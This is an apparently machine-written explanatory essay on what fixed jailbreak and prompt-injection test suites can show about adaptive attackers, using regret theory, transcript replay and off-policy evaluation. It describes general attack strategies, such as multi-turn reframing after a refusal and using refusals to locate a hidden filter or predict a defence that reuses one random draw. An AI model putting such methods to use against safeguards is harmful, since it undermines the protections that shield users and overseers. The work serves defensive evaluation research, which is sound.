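# What static attack suites can and cannot certify about adaptive adversaries

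## Frozen attack suites, oblivious attackers and adaptive attackers

A static attack suite is a fixed collection of inputs that testers send to an AI model to measure how often its safeguards fail. Such suites require few resources to run and put every model through the same test. Real attackers, however, read the model's answers and then try something else. Online learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions against an opponent, distinguishes opponents who settle every move beforehand from those who react. Its theorems about what a defender can guarantee against each kind help to show how much a score on a fixed suite is worth.

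The two main forms of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give stealing private data and sending unauthorised emails as typical aims of an injection.

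### From old attacks to a success rate

In a frozen suite, the attacks are fixed before the tested system runs, and every system receives the same ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe building a current one for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They took twelve existing techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and later dropped one that their automated judge could not score properly. They applied the techniques to 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories.

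Many jailbreak techniques have adjustable settings. The team tried out the settings on about 15 separate requests against three models and kept those that succeeded most often. This was a search for strong attacks guided by feedback, but the feedback came from those three models. The team then excluded from testing any model used to build the attacks, although one, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested by mistake, and they report the overlap. The exclusion keeps the comparison fair. It also means that, apart from Qwen2.5-7B, nobody fitted the attacks to the models being tested.

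Eight models with downloadable weights then received each request in plain form and in attacked form, always as a single message with no history and no follow-up. A judge built from several language models marked every answer as violating or not. The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts that drew a violating answer:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{violating answers under attack}}{\text{all answers evaluated under attack}}$$

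Across all models, the figure was 18.65% under attack, compared with 11.08% for the plain requests. Three of the eight models did better under attack than on the plain requests. They may have recognised the form of the jailbreak or failed to understand a garbled request, but the data do not show which.

The judge needs as much scrutiny as the models. On human-labelled answers, it passed 16.4% of the violating ones and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. If those error rates held across the benchmark, no model could score below 37.9%, however safe it was. The reported averages are far lower, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark must differ from those on the labelled set by an unknown amount. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons between systems.

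Changing the judge can reverse the conclusion about whether an attack works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language. The success rate was 96.0% according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and attributes part of such disagreement to different definitions of success.

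The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as broken if any of up to $K$ answers succeeds. If each attempt works independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% in 90 attempts without having improved. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore close to meaningless.

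### The repeated game and regret

Online learning theory describes a game of $T$ rounds between a learner and an adversary. In each round $t$, the adversary assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to every available action. The learner picks an action $X_t$, often by drawing it at random from a distribution it chooses, and suffers the loss of that action. Under full information, the learner then sees the loss of every action, just as an investor who buys one stock can still see the prices of the others. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it took. For example, a news site that shows a visitor one article can't observe whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

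The game can also describe AI testing, with the defended model, including its filters, as the learner and the attacker as the adversary. The attacker's move is a message, and the loss is 1 if the judge marks the reply as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. A model that does not change between messages still fits, as a learner that ignores its feedback. This mapping is an inference, because the theorists cited here had investors, websites and auctions in mind.

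A large total loss does not prove that the learner played badly, since the adversary may have made every action expensive. Theorists therefore compare the learner with the best single action it could have stuck to. The difference is the regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t$ of all the learner's actions so far, which gives

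$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big)-\min_{y}\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big).$$

If the learner loses 30 over 100 rounds and the best fixed action would have lost 22, the regret is 8. When regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as the best fixed action. Oddly, the formula's last term switches the learner's actions to $y$ but keeps the adversary's responses to the old actions. Policy regret, a rival measure, uses the adversary's responses to $y$ instead.

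The same notation separates the two adversaries. An oblivious adversary must choose loss functions that ignore everything but the current action:

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$$

for every pair of histories. With such an adversary the regret formula becomes simpler, because $f_t$ depends on $x_t$ alone. An adaptive adversary is free of this restriction, so its losses in round 40 may depend on what the learner did in rounds 1 to 39. Both may know the learner's algorithm. If the algorithm is random, the adaptive adversary also sees how the earlier draws came out, though not the draw of the current round.

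A frozen suite is oblivious because it has no branches that depend on the model's responses, not because it was written in advance. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, let even the adaptive adversary write down its whole strategy before the game starts, as a plan for every course the game might take. A booklet of instructions such as "if the model refuses, send this, otherwise send that" is therefore an adaptive attacker, even if its author finished it last year.

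### A sample of past attacks, a worst case, and a reacting attacker

A frozen suite is an oblivious adversary, because message 40 is the same whatever the model replied to message 39. But it is a weak one. A guarantee against oblivious adversaries covers every possible sequence, including the one a clever opponent would write after studying the learner's algorithm, while a suite usually contains attacks collected before the tested defence existed. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers commonly evaluate defences on a fixed set of known prompts that had worked on some earlier model when the prompts were published.

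So there are three levels of attacker. Write $L_D(s)$ for the expected total loss of a defence $D$ against a list of messages $s$, and $L_D(\sigma)$ for its loss against a strategy $\sigma$ that may react. If $s_0$ is the frozen suite, then

$$L_D(s_0)\;\le\;\max_{s} L_D(s)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma} L_D(\sigma).$$

The first inequality holds because the suite is one list among all possible lists. The second holds because an adaptive attacker can ignore the replies. The comparison assumes the same judge and the same number of messages, and applying it to attack suites is again an inference. The suite's score is then a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve, since an attacker can copy the suite, but it gives no upper bound.

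Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows how much worse the worst list can be than an ordinary one for deterministic learners, which make no random choices. Suppose there are $K$ actions and each loss is 0 or 1. The adversary works out which action the algorithm will take in round 1, gives that action loss 1 and gives all the others loss 0. It can then work out the action for round 2 and do the same, and so on through round $T$. The algorithm's total loss is $T$. Because the adversary assigned only $T$ units of loss across $K$ actions, at least one action has a total loss of at most $T/K$.

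Suppose the table of losses instead ignores the algorithm, and a fair coin decides which of two actions incurs a loss in each round. The same learner then loses about 500 times in 1,000 rounds on average, compared with 1,000 times against the tailored table. Both adversaries are oblivious, because both tables were complete before the first round. The results differ only because the adversary who wrote the tailored table knew the algorithm.

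This gap can widen as a suite ages. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers. They point to differences in how studies define success, newer models' better resistance to old attacks, and attacks that do not transfer from the models they were optimised on. A falling attack success rate on an old suite may therefore mean that models have become safer in general, or only that those particular attacks no longer work on them.

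Security researchers define adaptive attackers somewhat differently. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts according to a rule, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know that one is active, and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attack instances, which it says directly measure only the unaware attacker. Nasr and colleagues likewise call an attack adaptive when someone designs it against a particular defence. In online learning, an attacker who studies a defence and then writes a fixed list of attacks against it is still oblivious. Here "adaptive" has the learning-theory sense, meaning an attacker whose next move may depend on the replies.

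### Where reacting to the defence helps

Reacting sounds like an obvious advantage. Against a deterministic defence with known code it is worth nothing, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let $D$ be such a defence and $\sigma$ any adaptive strategy. The attacker first runs $\sigma$ against a private copy of $D$. The strategy sends $m_1$, the copy replies $x_1$, the strategy uses $x_1$ to choose $m_2$, and so on until the list $m_1,\dots,m_T$ is complete. The attacker then sends this list to the real system without looking at the answers. The real system makes no random choices, so given the same messages it passes through the same states as the copy and gives the same replies. The list therefore causes the same loss that $\sigma$ would have caused. (If $\sigma$ is randomised, we can fix its random choices to those that do the most damage.) Since $\sigma$ was arbitrary, the worst list is at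 least as bad for $D$ as the worst strategy, and the inequality above gives the converse.

Regret is also the same, because substituting the simulated replies into each $f_t$ leaves a function of the current action alone. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) relies on the fact that, for a deterministic learner, any guarantee against oblivious adversaries also holds against adaptive ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this is because an adversary who can predict every reply learns nothing new during the game.

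The list in the proof has the same form as a frozen suite, a file of messages sent in order regardless of the replies. It is strong because the attacker did all the reacting beforehand, on a copy of the system under attack. Against a different model, the same file is only a sample of past attacks. A frozen suite is therefore weak because it was tuned on a different system, not because it is static.

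The proof assumes that the defence is deterministic and that the attacker knows the defence. Language models often violate the first assumption because they usually sample each word from a probability distribution. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. By their stricter judge, no request succeeded when the model answered each one once, but half succeeded when it answered each one 100 times. Even an attacker who has the full weights cannot predict which of the 100 answers will be harmful without also knowing the random number generator's seed.

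A toy example shows how much an attacker can gain by reacting to replies. Suppose a defence picks one of ten filters at random at the start and keeps it, and each of ten attacks beats a different filter. An attacker who sends a fixed list of 100 attacks expects 10 successes, whatever the list, because each attack has a one in ten chance of beating the chosen filter. An attacker who reads the replies can try the attacks in turn until one works, then repeat it for the remaining messages. This attacker fails 4.5 times on average and so expects 95.5 successes.

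If the developer chooses the filter deliberately instead of at random, and tells no one, the calculation is the same for an attacker who has no idea which filter it is.

How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on how success is scored and how much the replies reveal. If a single success in 100 messages is enough, a fixed list that contains all ten attacks always succeeds, and adapting adds nothing. But if there are 1,024 possible filters and each refusal reveals which half of the remaining filters contains the one in use, ten messages identify the filter and the eleventh gets through. A fixed list of eleven attacks has about a 1% chance of containing the one that works. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) similarly models an adaptive attacker as someone who holds beliefs about unknown features of a system and updates them after each reply. On that view, a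 good defence should also slow down the attacker's learning.

Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, usually don't know its defence. They often work through the same text box as any customer and cannot see the weights, hidden instructions or filters. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker with just this access, and *AlcaTRAz* calls an attacker who knows that a defence is active, but not its exact rule, a realistic deployment scenario. Computer security traditionally assumes that the attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues follow that tradition in arguing for attacks built around each defence, having broken most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. A red-teamer who starts without that knowledge has to get it from the system's replies, but the attacks in a frozen suite do not change in response to replies.

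## What replaying a transcript measures

When developers replace a model, they often have recordings of attacks on the old one and may want to try them on the new one. But the attacker in a recording was responding to the old model. Developers can replay the attacker's messages unchanged or have someone write new ones in response to the new model, and the two tests can give opposite results. Regret theorists faced the same problem when they asked how much a learner would have lost by acting differently.

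### An action played in secret

Ordinary regret subtracts from the learner's loss a benchmark that swaps in a fixed action $y$ one round at a time and leaves the history alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big).$$

Arora and colleagues object that no learner could ever be in the situation that this sum describes, with the adversary reacting to the original actions while the learner somehow plays $y$ in secret. Policy regret replaces the benchmark with the loss of a learner who really plays $y$ from the start:

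$$P_T(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Both measures then use whichever $y$ makes the difference largest.

Against an oblivious adversary, the loss at round $t$ from playing $y$ after the actual history, $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$, equals the loss from having played $y$ in every round, $f_t(y,\dots,y)$. Feng and Loh (2018) explain in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that the losses depend only on the current action, so both expressions reduce to $f_t(y)$.

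Against an adaptive adversary, a learner can have low ordinary regret and still play badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an adversary that always responds to a particular action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action loses almost every round, but its ordinary regret barely grows because every alternative would also have had a loss of 1 in those rounds.

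*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a small game in which the two measures rank learners in opposite orders. In terms of losses, if the learner's last two actions differed, every action has a loss of 1. If they were the same, repeating that action has a loss of ½ and switching has a loss of 0. Over 100 rounds, leaving aside the start, a learner who alternates between two actions loses 100. Its ordinary regret is 0, since no other action would have had a smaller loss in any round, but its policy regret is 50, since repeating one action throughout would have lost only 50. A learner who repeats one action has a policy regret of 0 and an ordinary regret of 50, because with the losses held fixed, switching would have had a loss of 0 in every round.

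The same paper proves that low ordinary regret implies low policy regret when both players use stable low-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if its choices change little on average when the opponent's last few moves change. An attacker who switches approaches after a single refusal is not stable in this sense. Without a restriction like stability, an adaptive adversary can make any learner's policy regret grow in proportion to $T$.

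### Three ways to reuse an attack

To apply these formulas to model testing, let the action in each round be the choice of model that writes the reply. Call the old model $a$ and the new one $b$, and let $f_t$ be the probability that the attacker succeeds in round $t$. This mapping is an inference, since the regret papers do not discuss tests of language models. The secret substitution becomes $f_t(a,\dots,a,b)$, where the old model has written every reply so far and the new one writes the next. The policy-regret version is $f_t(b,\dots,b)$, where the new model has written every reply from the start.

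Transcript replay gives the new model a recorded conversation, including the original replies, and scores only its next reply. Input replay sends the recorded attacker messages one by one while the new model writes all the replies. In a live attack, the attacker reads those replies before choosing each message.

| Test | Whose replies the attacker was reading | Whose replies are in the context | Term in the formulas |
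|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript replay | Old model's | Old model's | $f_t(a,\dots,a,b)$, ordinary regret |
| Input replay | Old model's | New model's | Neither |
| Live attack | New model's | New model's | $f_t(b,\dots,b)$, policy regret |

Input replay matches neither term for the original attacker, but it accurately tests the model against an attacker who would send the recorded messages whatever the model replied.

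If every attack is a single message in a fresh conversation, as in the MLCommons benchmark, there are no earlier replies, so the three tests are identical. With longer scripts, transcript replay and input replay can give different results even when the attacker never reacts, because a model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that early messages often establish context and need not draw a harmful answer themselves. The old model's replies therefore matter both because they influenced what the attacker sent next and because they are part of the text that the new model continues.

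*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a multi-turn test should report: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the model's safeguards, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success requires a completed task or just a single harmful reply. The list should also include the two middle columns of the table.

Transcript replay can work well when the people in the recordings are ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes conversations with a deployed model, cuts each off after a randomly chosen user message, has a candidate model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. They call this a single-turn approximation, which may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns. In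 preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

One comparison comes close to measuring the difference between $f_t(a,\dots,a,b)$ and $f_t(b,\dots,b)$. In it, GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 and others that they had held with GPT-5.4 itself. For the largest errors, the choice of conversations mattered less than technical mismatches between the test setup and the real product. Without those mismatches, the worst error across 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with the 21-fold error seen in one category.

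Most of these users were probably not trying to break the model, so their next message might have been much the same with either of two similar models. An attacker has a strong reason to pay attention to the difference. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to adversarial evaluations and red-teaming.

### A refusal that changes the next message

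In a hypothetical two-message attack, the old model responded to the first message with a clarifying question, and the attacker replied with a follow-up that succeeded half the time. The new model refuses the first message. It also withstands the recorded follow-up, whether the conversation contains the old model's question or the new model's refusal. But an attacker who saw the refusal would send a different follow-up, which succeeds against the new model 80% of the time.

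Transcript replay gives an attack success rate of 0%, because the new model does not comply when shown the first message, the old question and the recorded follow-up. Input replay also gives 0%, because the recorded follow-up arrives after the refusal and has no effect. The live attack succeeds 80% of the time. In symbols, $f_2(a,b)=0$ but $f_2(b,b)=0.8$, while the old model's own rate is $f_2(a,a)=0.5$.

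Over 1,000 conversations, the old model fails 500 times. By ordinary regret, keeping it leads to 500 more failures than switching to the new one, but by policy regret it leads to 300 fewer. A developer who relied on either replay would switch models and end up with more successful attacks. Running the replays 10,000 times instead of 1,000 would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

Input replay and the live attack can give different results only in conversations where the live attacker departs from the recorded messages. Each such conversation changes the count by at most one, so if attackers would depart from the recorded messages in 10% of conversations, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. In the example, they depart every time, so the bound allows a difference of any size.

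Someone who had studied the new model could write a two-message script that includes the second follow-up, and input replay of that script would give 80%.

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports a real case with this structure. It let an attacker converse with several commercial models for up to ten rounds, and the attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations. Three of the successes came on the first message, so a recording of that message would contain the whole attack. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the first request, the attacker reframed it, and all three judges rated the second reply as largely or fully compliant. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

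### When the old replies cause the failure

Transcript replay can also overstate the risk. Suppose the old model complied with the first message and the recorded follow-up asks for more. The new model would always refuse the first message, and no follow-up would change that. But the transcript shows the old model's compliant reply as if it were the new model's own, and the new model then complies with the follow-up 60% of the time. Transcript replay therefore gives a success rate of 60%, while input replay and the live attack both give 0%.

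Input replay, like any frozen suite, gives a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve, but transcript replay does so only if the interface lets users supply the model's earlier replies.

Anthropic uses this effect deliberately to stress-test its Claude models. In the test, a newer model continues from the middle of real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm in which older models sometimes responded poorly. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic says the test measures whether a model can recover from a worse predecessor's replies, not how it would behave from the start of a conversation.

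In Anthropic's other multi-turn tests on the same subject, the figures were 86%, 78% and 56%. The scenarios differ, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the inherited replies, and Opus 4.5 did better on the supposedly harder test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing models on 48 reasoning tasks each, with and without their own earlier replies in the context. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without the replies, and in 5 only with them. These were not safety tests, but they show that earlier replies can change the final one. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the target's own replies can contribute to a jailbreak's success.

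The direction of the error depends on the old model. If it was more cautious than the new one, its refusals may make the new model more likely to refuse, in which case transcript replay understates the risk. Input replay avoids inherited replies but can produce incoherent conversations, for example when the recorded attacker thanks the model for a list it never wrote. The model may resist such a message only because the message doesn't fit the conversation.

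### When logs can replace a live test

Websites had a similar problem before chatbots did. A news site that wants to try a new rule for choosing articles has logs from the old rule, but they contain only bandit feedback, meaning they record how readers responded to the articles shown and not how they would have responded to others. Off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new rule (or policy) from such logs, works under certain conditions.

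*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives a replay procedure and proves it correct. The system that produced the log must choose among $K$ articles uniformly at random. For each logged visit, the evaluator checks which article the new algorithm would have shown. If it matches the logged article, the evaluator keeps the visit, counts any click and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit. A match has probability $1/K$ whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits have the same distribution as live ones. With 20 articles, keeping 1,000 visits requires 20,000 logged visits on average.

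The proof also requires visits to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the algorithm may learn from the visitors but they may not react to it. In a test of a fixed model against an adaptive attacker, the attacker learns from a model that does not change. Changes in the distribution cause trouble even when they are not reactions to the algorithm. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that because replay discards most of the log, the algorithm must follow the same changes with only a fraction $1/K$ of the visits.

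Importance weighting relaxes the demand for uniform choices. In the version that Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe, the old policy $\mu$ took action $a_k$ in context $x_k$ with a known probability and received the result $r_k$. The estimate for a new policy $\nu$ is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\nu(a_k\mid x_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid x_k)}\,r_k.$$

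Suppose a system sent canned reply A 90% of the time and canned reply B 10% of the time, and its successor sends A 10% of the time and B 90%. In 1,000 logged conversations from the first system, 90 of the 900 with A failed, as did 40 of the 100 with B. To estimate the successor's failure rate, we give each A conversation a weight of 1/9 and each B conversation a weight of 9. The estimate is $(90/9+40\times 9)/1{,}000=37\%$, compared with an unweighted failure rate of 13% in the log.

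The method needs coverage, which means the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one might take. If it took some of them very rarely, a few records with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Dudík and colleagues reduce this noise by adding a model that predicts the results, and their combined estimate is unbiased if either that model or the logged probabilities are accurate. But no refinement can supply data that the log lacks. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) describes coverage as an information-theoretic limit on all off-policy methods.

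Dudík and colleagues also assume that earlier actions do not affect later contexts. They contrast this with medicine, where a treatment changes the patient's later condition. A conversation resembles the medical case, but weighting can still work if the weights cover every earlier reply. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which deals with online advertising, shows that only the probabilities that differ between the old and the new system enter the weight. For a two-message attack, let $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ be the models' reply probabilities, $p$ the probability of the first message and $\sigma$ the attacker's rule for choosing the second. The weight of a conversation up to the second message is then

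$$\frac{p(m_1)\,\pi_b(x_1\mid m_1)\,\sigma(m_2\mid m_1,x_1)}{p(m_1)\,\pi_a(x_1\mid m_1)\,\sigma(m_2\mid m_1,x_1)}=\frac{\pi_b(x_1\mid m_1)}{\pi_a(x_1\mid m_1)}.$$

If attackers react to both models by the same rule, that rule cancels in the comparison, so nobody needs to know what it is. Applying this result to attacks is an inference.

A log of live attacks could therefore, in principle, have revealed the 80% failure rate in the earlier example. Suppose the old model had refused the first message 5% of the time, in the same words as the new one. The attacker would then have seen a refusal and sent the more dangerous follow-up in about 50 of 1,000 logged attacks. Those 50 conversations each get a weight of 20, and the rest get 0. If the new model writes the last reply in all 50 and fails in 40, the estimate is $40\times 20/1{,}000=80\%$. If the old model never refused, the log contains no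 such conversations, and the method can't estimate the failure rate.

### What attack transcripts lack

Coverage is hard to get even in ordinary use because models write free text. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. When a new system differed meaningfully from the one that produced the log, only 19% to 49% of logged replies fell in the region typical of that system. Even with stabilised weights, the method picked the better of two systems 47% of the time, which is close to chance. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated judge got 94% of the comparisons right.

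To test a new model on single prompts, the tester can run the model on them. This is only partly sufficient when the attacker reacts to the model's replies, because the tester can generate the new replies but not the messages the recorded attacker would have sent in response.

Attack transcripts are also not a random sample. Collectors often keep the attempts that succeeded, and some of those succeeded by chance, so even the old model would fail less often if the tester reran them. Everyday logs have a similar bias because users choose their models. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise prose, pick a model known for it and then rate it more favourably. They prove that replaying models on stored prompts can recover each model's true average performance if a small randomised experiment supplies unbiased scores. But the proof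 covers a single round of generation, and they state that its assumptions generally fail in repeated, adaptive or multi-round interactions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) deals with this by evaluating each turn as a separate decision, and does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

The most serious gap in replaying a transcript is that the attacker can't react to the new model. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* gives a general condition for replay: the tester must know every causal step between the change and the measurement. Testing an image classifier meets this condition because the pictures stay the same whichever classifier labels them. In an attack, the outcome also depends on which message the attacker chooses to send after seeing the new model's first reply. A transcript records one such choice,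 made in response to one reply, so it doesn't show how the attacker would respond to a different reply.

If the log does not contain the reactions, someone has to model them. The advertising study does this by assuming that advertisers bid rationally and that the system changes slowly enough for the market to stay in equilibrium, but a new AI model can differ from the old one far too much for the second assumption to hold. For AI agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls direct estimates from old records severely biased and instead trains a model to simulate how the environment would respond to the new agent.

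A tester can similarly use a language model as the attacker. It may miss attacks that real attackers would try, and it may be more or less skilled than most of them. But if it interacts directly with the new model, its success rate is again a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, apart from sampling and judging errors.

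## Regret bounds that survive an adaptive attacker

Tests give only lower bounds on the best attacker's success, but online learning theory gives upper bounds on the defender's regret, though not on its total loss. These upper bounds hold however the attacker reacts. They apply to a defender who chooses one of $K$ actions, such as filters, in each round and learns from the results.

The simplest way to learn is to use whichever action has the smallest total loss so far, a rule called follow the leader. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a sequence of losses that defeats it. One action has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From round 2 on, the leading action always has a loss of 1. The learner therefore loses almost every round, while either action alone would have lost only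 about half of them, so the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is about $T/2$.

### Hedge

The Hedge algorithm changes its preferences gradually and chooses at random. Let $\ell_{t,k}$ be the loss of action $k$ in round $t$, and $L_{t,k}$ its total loss up to and including that round. In round $t$, Hedge picks action $k$ with probability

$$w_{t,k}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,k}}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}}.$$

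The learning rate $\eta>0$ sets how strongly losses affect Hedge's choices. At $\eta=0.1$, Hedge is about 0.37 times as likely to choose an action as another with ten fewer losses. As $\eta$ grows, Hedge approaches follow the leader.

De Rooij and colleagues derive the regret bound in a few steps. Hedge's expected loss in round $t$ is $h_t=\sum_k w_{t,k}\ell_{t,k}$. They compare it with the "mix loss", which is never larger and is much easier to add up:

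$$m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,k}}.$$

Write $W_t=\sum_k e^{-\eta L_{t,k}}$, so that $W_0=K$. Substituting the formula for the weights turns the sum inside the logarithm into $W_t/W_{t-1}$. When we add the mix losses over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{W_T}{K}\;\le\;L^*+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

Here $L^*$ is the total loss of the best action. The inequality holds because $W_T$ is a sum of positive terms, one of which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$.

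It remains to bound the difference between $h_t$ and $m_t$. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives $h_t-m_t\le\eta/8$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to give up on bad actions. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because Hedge overreacts to recent losses. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, and the bound becomes

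$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t-L^*\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln K}.$$

With ten filters and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected number of losses is at most 107 more than the best filter's, or about 1% of rounds. With twenty filters, the bound is 122. Setting $\eta$ requires $T$. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can start with a small value and restart with double that value each time the rounds run out, which makes the constant in the bound larger.

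### A fresh draw in every round

The derivation assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so it holds for every such sequence, including one that an attacker chooses during the game. The attacker may know the weights and all the earlier draws. But the weights depend only on past losses, and Hedge makes a new draw in each round. Knowing the earlier draws therefore doesn't change the probabilities the attacker faces, and the expected loss in the round is still $h_t$.

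A single run can have more losses than expected. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which covers sums whose terms depend on what came before, the excess is greater than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. In the ten-filter example, the regret stays below 260 with 99% probability.

Reusing one random draw throughout the game destroys the guarantee against an adaptive adversary. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm subtracts a random bonus from each action's total loss and picks the action with the smallest result. Against an oblivious adversary, the learner's expected loss is the same whether it draws the bonuses once or anew each round. *Relax and Localize* (2012) points out that earlier versions reused a single draw because they assumed an oblivious adversary.

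Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, warn that an adaptive adversary may work out the reused bonuses and exploit them. With two actions, only the difference between the bonuses matters. The attacker gives a loss of 1 to the action the learner is using until the learner switches, which reveals the difference to within one unit. The attacker can then predict every choice and give that action a loss of 1. The learner loses nearly every round, while each action alone would have lost about half of them, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000, compared with Hedge's bound of 59 for two actions.

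Fresh bonuses in each round restore the bound, which Hutter and Poland prove by working backwards from the last round. The learner's probabilities there depend only on earlier losses, so knowing the earlier draws does not help the attacker choose the final losses. The same then holds for the last two rounds together, and so on back to round 1. The best adaptive attacker therefore does no more damage than the best fixed sequence. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) and *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) use similar reductions. The argument requires full information, because under bandit feedback the learner's earlier draws determine which losses it sees and so influence its later choices.

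The defence in the earlier toy example, which drew one of ten filters and kept it, has the same weakness as the reused bonuses. If it drew a new filter for every message, each attack would have a one-in-ten chance of success whatever the attacker had learned, and the expected number of successes in 100 messages would fall from 95.5 to 10. Redrawing barely helps if the attacker needs only one success, because the chance of at least one in 100 messages is still above 99.99%.

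### When the learner sees only one loss

A defender can sometimes get full information by running every filter on every message and checking which would have stopped it. But if the defences change the model's reply, the defender sees only how the chosen defence performed. Even that feedback is accurate only if the defender notices successful attacks, because an unnoticed one is recorded as a loss of 0.

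The EXP3 algorithm runs Hedge on losses that it estimates by importance weighting. If it chose action $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$, it records a loss of $\ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t}$ for that action and 0 for all the others. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove that

$$\overline{R}_T\le\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is 679, about six times Hedge's.

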